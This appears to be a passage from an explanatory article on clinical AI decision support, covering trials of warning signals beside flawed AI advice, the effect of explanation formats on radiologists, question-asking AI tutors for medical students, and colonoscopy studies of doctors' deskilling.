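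Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Most of the marks were for the top diagnosis, so the gain probably reflects more correct diagnoses and not just fuller answers.

If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with accurate advice, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. In the group's first trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points across all six cases, so the warnings may have prevented about half of the harm. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and the second had no group with only accurate advice.

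The trial also doesn't show how much each of the two cues contributed to the gain. The light is the more plausible cause, because it singled out recommendations for checking. A test score could easily backfire. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had read that their AI was 96% accurate, and they lost confidence in their own answers when it began to fail.

### When the light is wrong

A light can stay green beside a wrong recommendation or turn red beside a right one. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show how doctors react to either mistake.

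A false green is the more dangerous of the two, but it was unlikely in the trial. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's answers themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models' answers to match. Other models may well make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. On Nadkarni and Omar's misleading cases, for example, the models mostly chose the same wrong diagnosis. A doctor who rightly doubted that diagnosis could then see a green light showing that three more models agreed with ChatGPT.

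Each false red does less harm, but false reds would be common if the AI were usually right. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Red lights per 100 recommendations | Share of red lights that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 45 | 11% |
| 15% | 21 | 41% |
| 5% | 14 | 70% |

With the same light, nearly nine in ten warnings would be justified in the trial, but only three in ten with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Doctors would probably start to ignore the warnings if so few were justified. At Penda's clinics, officers often didn't act on red alerts even though most were justified.

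The rule for the colours makes this problem worse. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 85% would turn the light red, even though a recommendation with that rating should usually be right. The threshold also rises as the model improves.

A red light also doesn't name the right diagnosis. Hesitating over a misleading case was often not enough for the Dutch residents who lacked the relevant knowledge. The Lahore doctors may have benefited because they could work out the answer once they had a reason to look again. A doctor who can't might benefit more from seeing the other three models' diagnoses.

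### Explanations that can be checked

An explanation can show the doctor what is wrong with an answer if it contains a claim the doctor can check, such as the invented electromyogram in the first Lahore trial. The X-ray markings in Jabbour's study contained no such claim and barely helped. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not why that part should indicate pneumonia.

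Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The skin study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested explanations written by an LLM. Columbia DBMI reports that these explanations raised the diagnostic accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would improve the public's accuracy overall only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time.

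The primary care physicians in the study did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong, though few of their answers were correct to begin with. Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person treats the explanation as part of the evidence.

Beginners seem vulnerable to AI errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none, though a trial this size could have missed a modest benefit.

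The format of an explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's answer was right | Gain over no AI in points (95% interval) | Radiologists' answer matched the AI's when it was right | Matched when it was wrong |
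|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was also correct.

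Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the AI's mistakes. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning evidently helped them catch few errors that they would have missed with the diagnosis alone.

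Much of the gain may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 gave this diagnosis when it reasoned step by step, partly because the long-standing blindness suggested an old disease in that eye. When it listed five possible diagnoses instead, the first was a cancer that had spread to the eye from elsewhere, and melanoma was not on the list.

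Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. Radiologists got 94% of those cases right with it, 96% with the list and 78% with no AI. But this analysis leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and the step-by-step version kept its lead in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

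The list produced the more worrying result, since listing alternatives is a standard remedy for premature closure. Radiologists mostly adopted the list's first entry even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first entry, the correct diagnosis was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That would be similar to what Kämmer and colleagues found in their checklist experiment, where students did worst when the printed list omitted the right diagnosis. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the list's wrong answers may simply have been more plausible than those in the other formats.

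An explanation also isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments, GPT-5.4's visible answers usually didn't mention the misleading sentence. Doctors can check whether the stated reasons are true and support the diagnosis, but they can't rely on the explanation to show what influenced the model's answer.

### Questions in place of answers

An AI that gives no diagnosis can't persuade the doctor of a wrong one. It could ask the doctor treating the woman with the clot how pneumonia explains her low oxygen, or whether she has had surgery recently. Bihorac, who has worked in academic medicine for more than 20 years, describes teaching residents with questions like these. If a resident proposed ALS for the patient with drooping eyelids, Bihorac would ask what the resident made of the eyelids. That question is more useful than a general instruction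 to reconsider, because it draws attention to the finding that doesn't fit.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial about two studies of medical students, contrasts AI as a "cognitive scaffold" that supports learning with the "plausibility trap" of convincing misinformation. Few studies have tested whether students retain any benefit once the AI is removed. Bihorac describes one that did, a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues. Fourth-year medical students in China worked with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, an AI that gave answers on request, or no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose a difficult case.

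| How the students had started | Solved the case a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that only prompted them to reason | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

This is close to a test of whether an AI improves people's own judgement, since the students had to manage without it. Those who had struggled alone did worst, which counts against the idea that students learn most from hard cases when nobody helps them. The result also gives no sign that access to AI answers harmed their learning, at least compared with having no AI.

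However, the result rests on a single case. An AI tutor might have asked about something that was useful for that case but not for most others. Fan and colleagues also analysed only 389 of the 496 students they randomised. The missing 107 probably outnumber the students who solved the case. Of the three groups, the one that had to explain its reasoning sounds like it had the most tiring task. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of that group than the others, its results would look better than they should.

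If the 389 students were split evenly among the three groups, the true lead of the group given questions over the group given answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 20, rather than the 10 observed. The 5-point lead of the group given answers over the group without AI could easily be due to chance. Even in the best group, three quarters of the students got the case wrong. The study also tested only students learning to diagnose, so it provides little evidence of how experienced doctors would respond to the same questions.

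An AI can also criticise the doctor's answer, as Everett's system did and, in different ways, the tools in Kenya and Nigeria. Scores rose in Everett's trial, but diagnoses did not improve in Nigeria, where the health workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. Doctors therefore need to check the AI's criticisms as carefully as they would check its diagnoses.

An AI has to read an answer to criticise it, and may then anchor on that answer. The same can happen when the AI asks questions instead. After reading "pneumonia", it may ask which antibiotics the patient has already taken when it should ask about her leg. This should be less likely if the AI reads only the facts of the case before choosing its questions, but none of these trials compared the two arrangements. They also didn't compare the same model asking questions, criticising answers and giving answers.

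Questions also take time. A tutor can withhold an answer to help a student learn, but an AI tool that detects signs of a possible clot in a real patient should report it. One compromise is for the AI to ask its question first and give its diagnosis a minute later. The doctor would then have to think about the finding that doesn't fit before seeing an answer, and the patient would still be protected if the doctor missed what it meant.

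### What is left when the AI is off

The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

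Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

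A Norwegian trial then tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

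| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower than at the start, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds fell by 31%. A lasting loss as large as Poland's therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

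The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for its marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI during colonoscopy. A doctor with that habit could do worse on days without AI while still knowing how to recognise an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI has gone.

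The Polish drop may also have had little to do with AI. On 1 January 2022, shortly after the centres began using AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the freed places to patients on their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases, and they did not compare the results with those of a centre that never used AI.

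The results in the column for examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points on average, yet the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before they started using it. That difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either AI had made the doctors worse even when they had its help, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. Having fewer to find would also explain some of the drop in examinations without AI. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer.

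The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's last phase also came well over a year after its first, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors seem to have learned little from the AI. They found more growths while it was on, but they finished at about their starting level once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

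A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is more encouraging. According to the October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study compared more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years and found no decline in performance in those done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. But the study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI.

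*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without the AI, with invasive cancer found at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, and the patients were not randomised, so those examined without AI may have been sicker.

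In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues agree that it can only suggest a hypothesis. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong.

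Colonoscopy is also a poor guide to diagnosing a breathless patient, because spotting a growth on a moving image depends on sustained attention, while suspecting a clot depends on knowing which findings suggest one and asking about them. That knowledge might fade more slowly, or a doctor who always gets a list of diagnoses from an AI might gradually stop asking the questions. The Fan trial measured what students learned, so it can't show whether qualified doctors would lose knowledge they already have.

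Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. This seems sensible even if the Polish result is wrong, because the system will sometimes fail. But a hospital would need a long time to spot a decline in one doctor from these records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after, and the experienced Norwegian doctors averaged fewer than 200 in each phase. Misdiagnoses are rarer than adenomas and harder to count, so a hospital would probably learn more by regularly giving its doctors test cases without AI, some of them designed to mislead.
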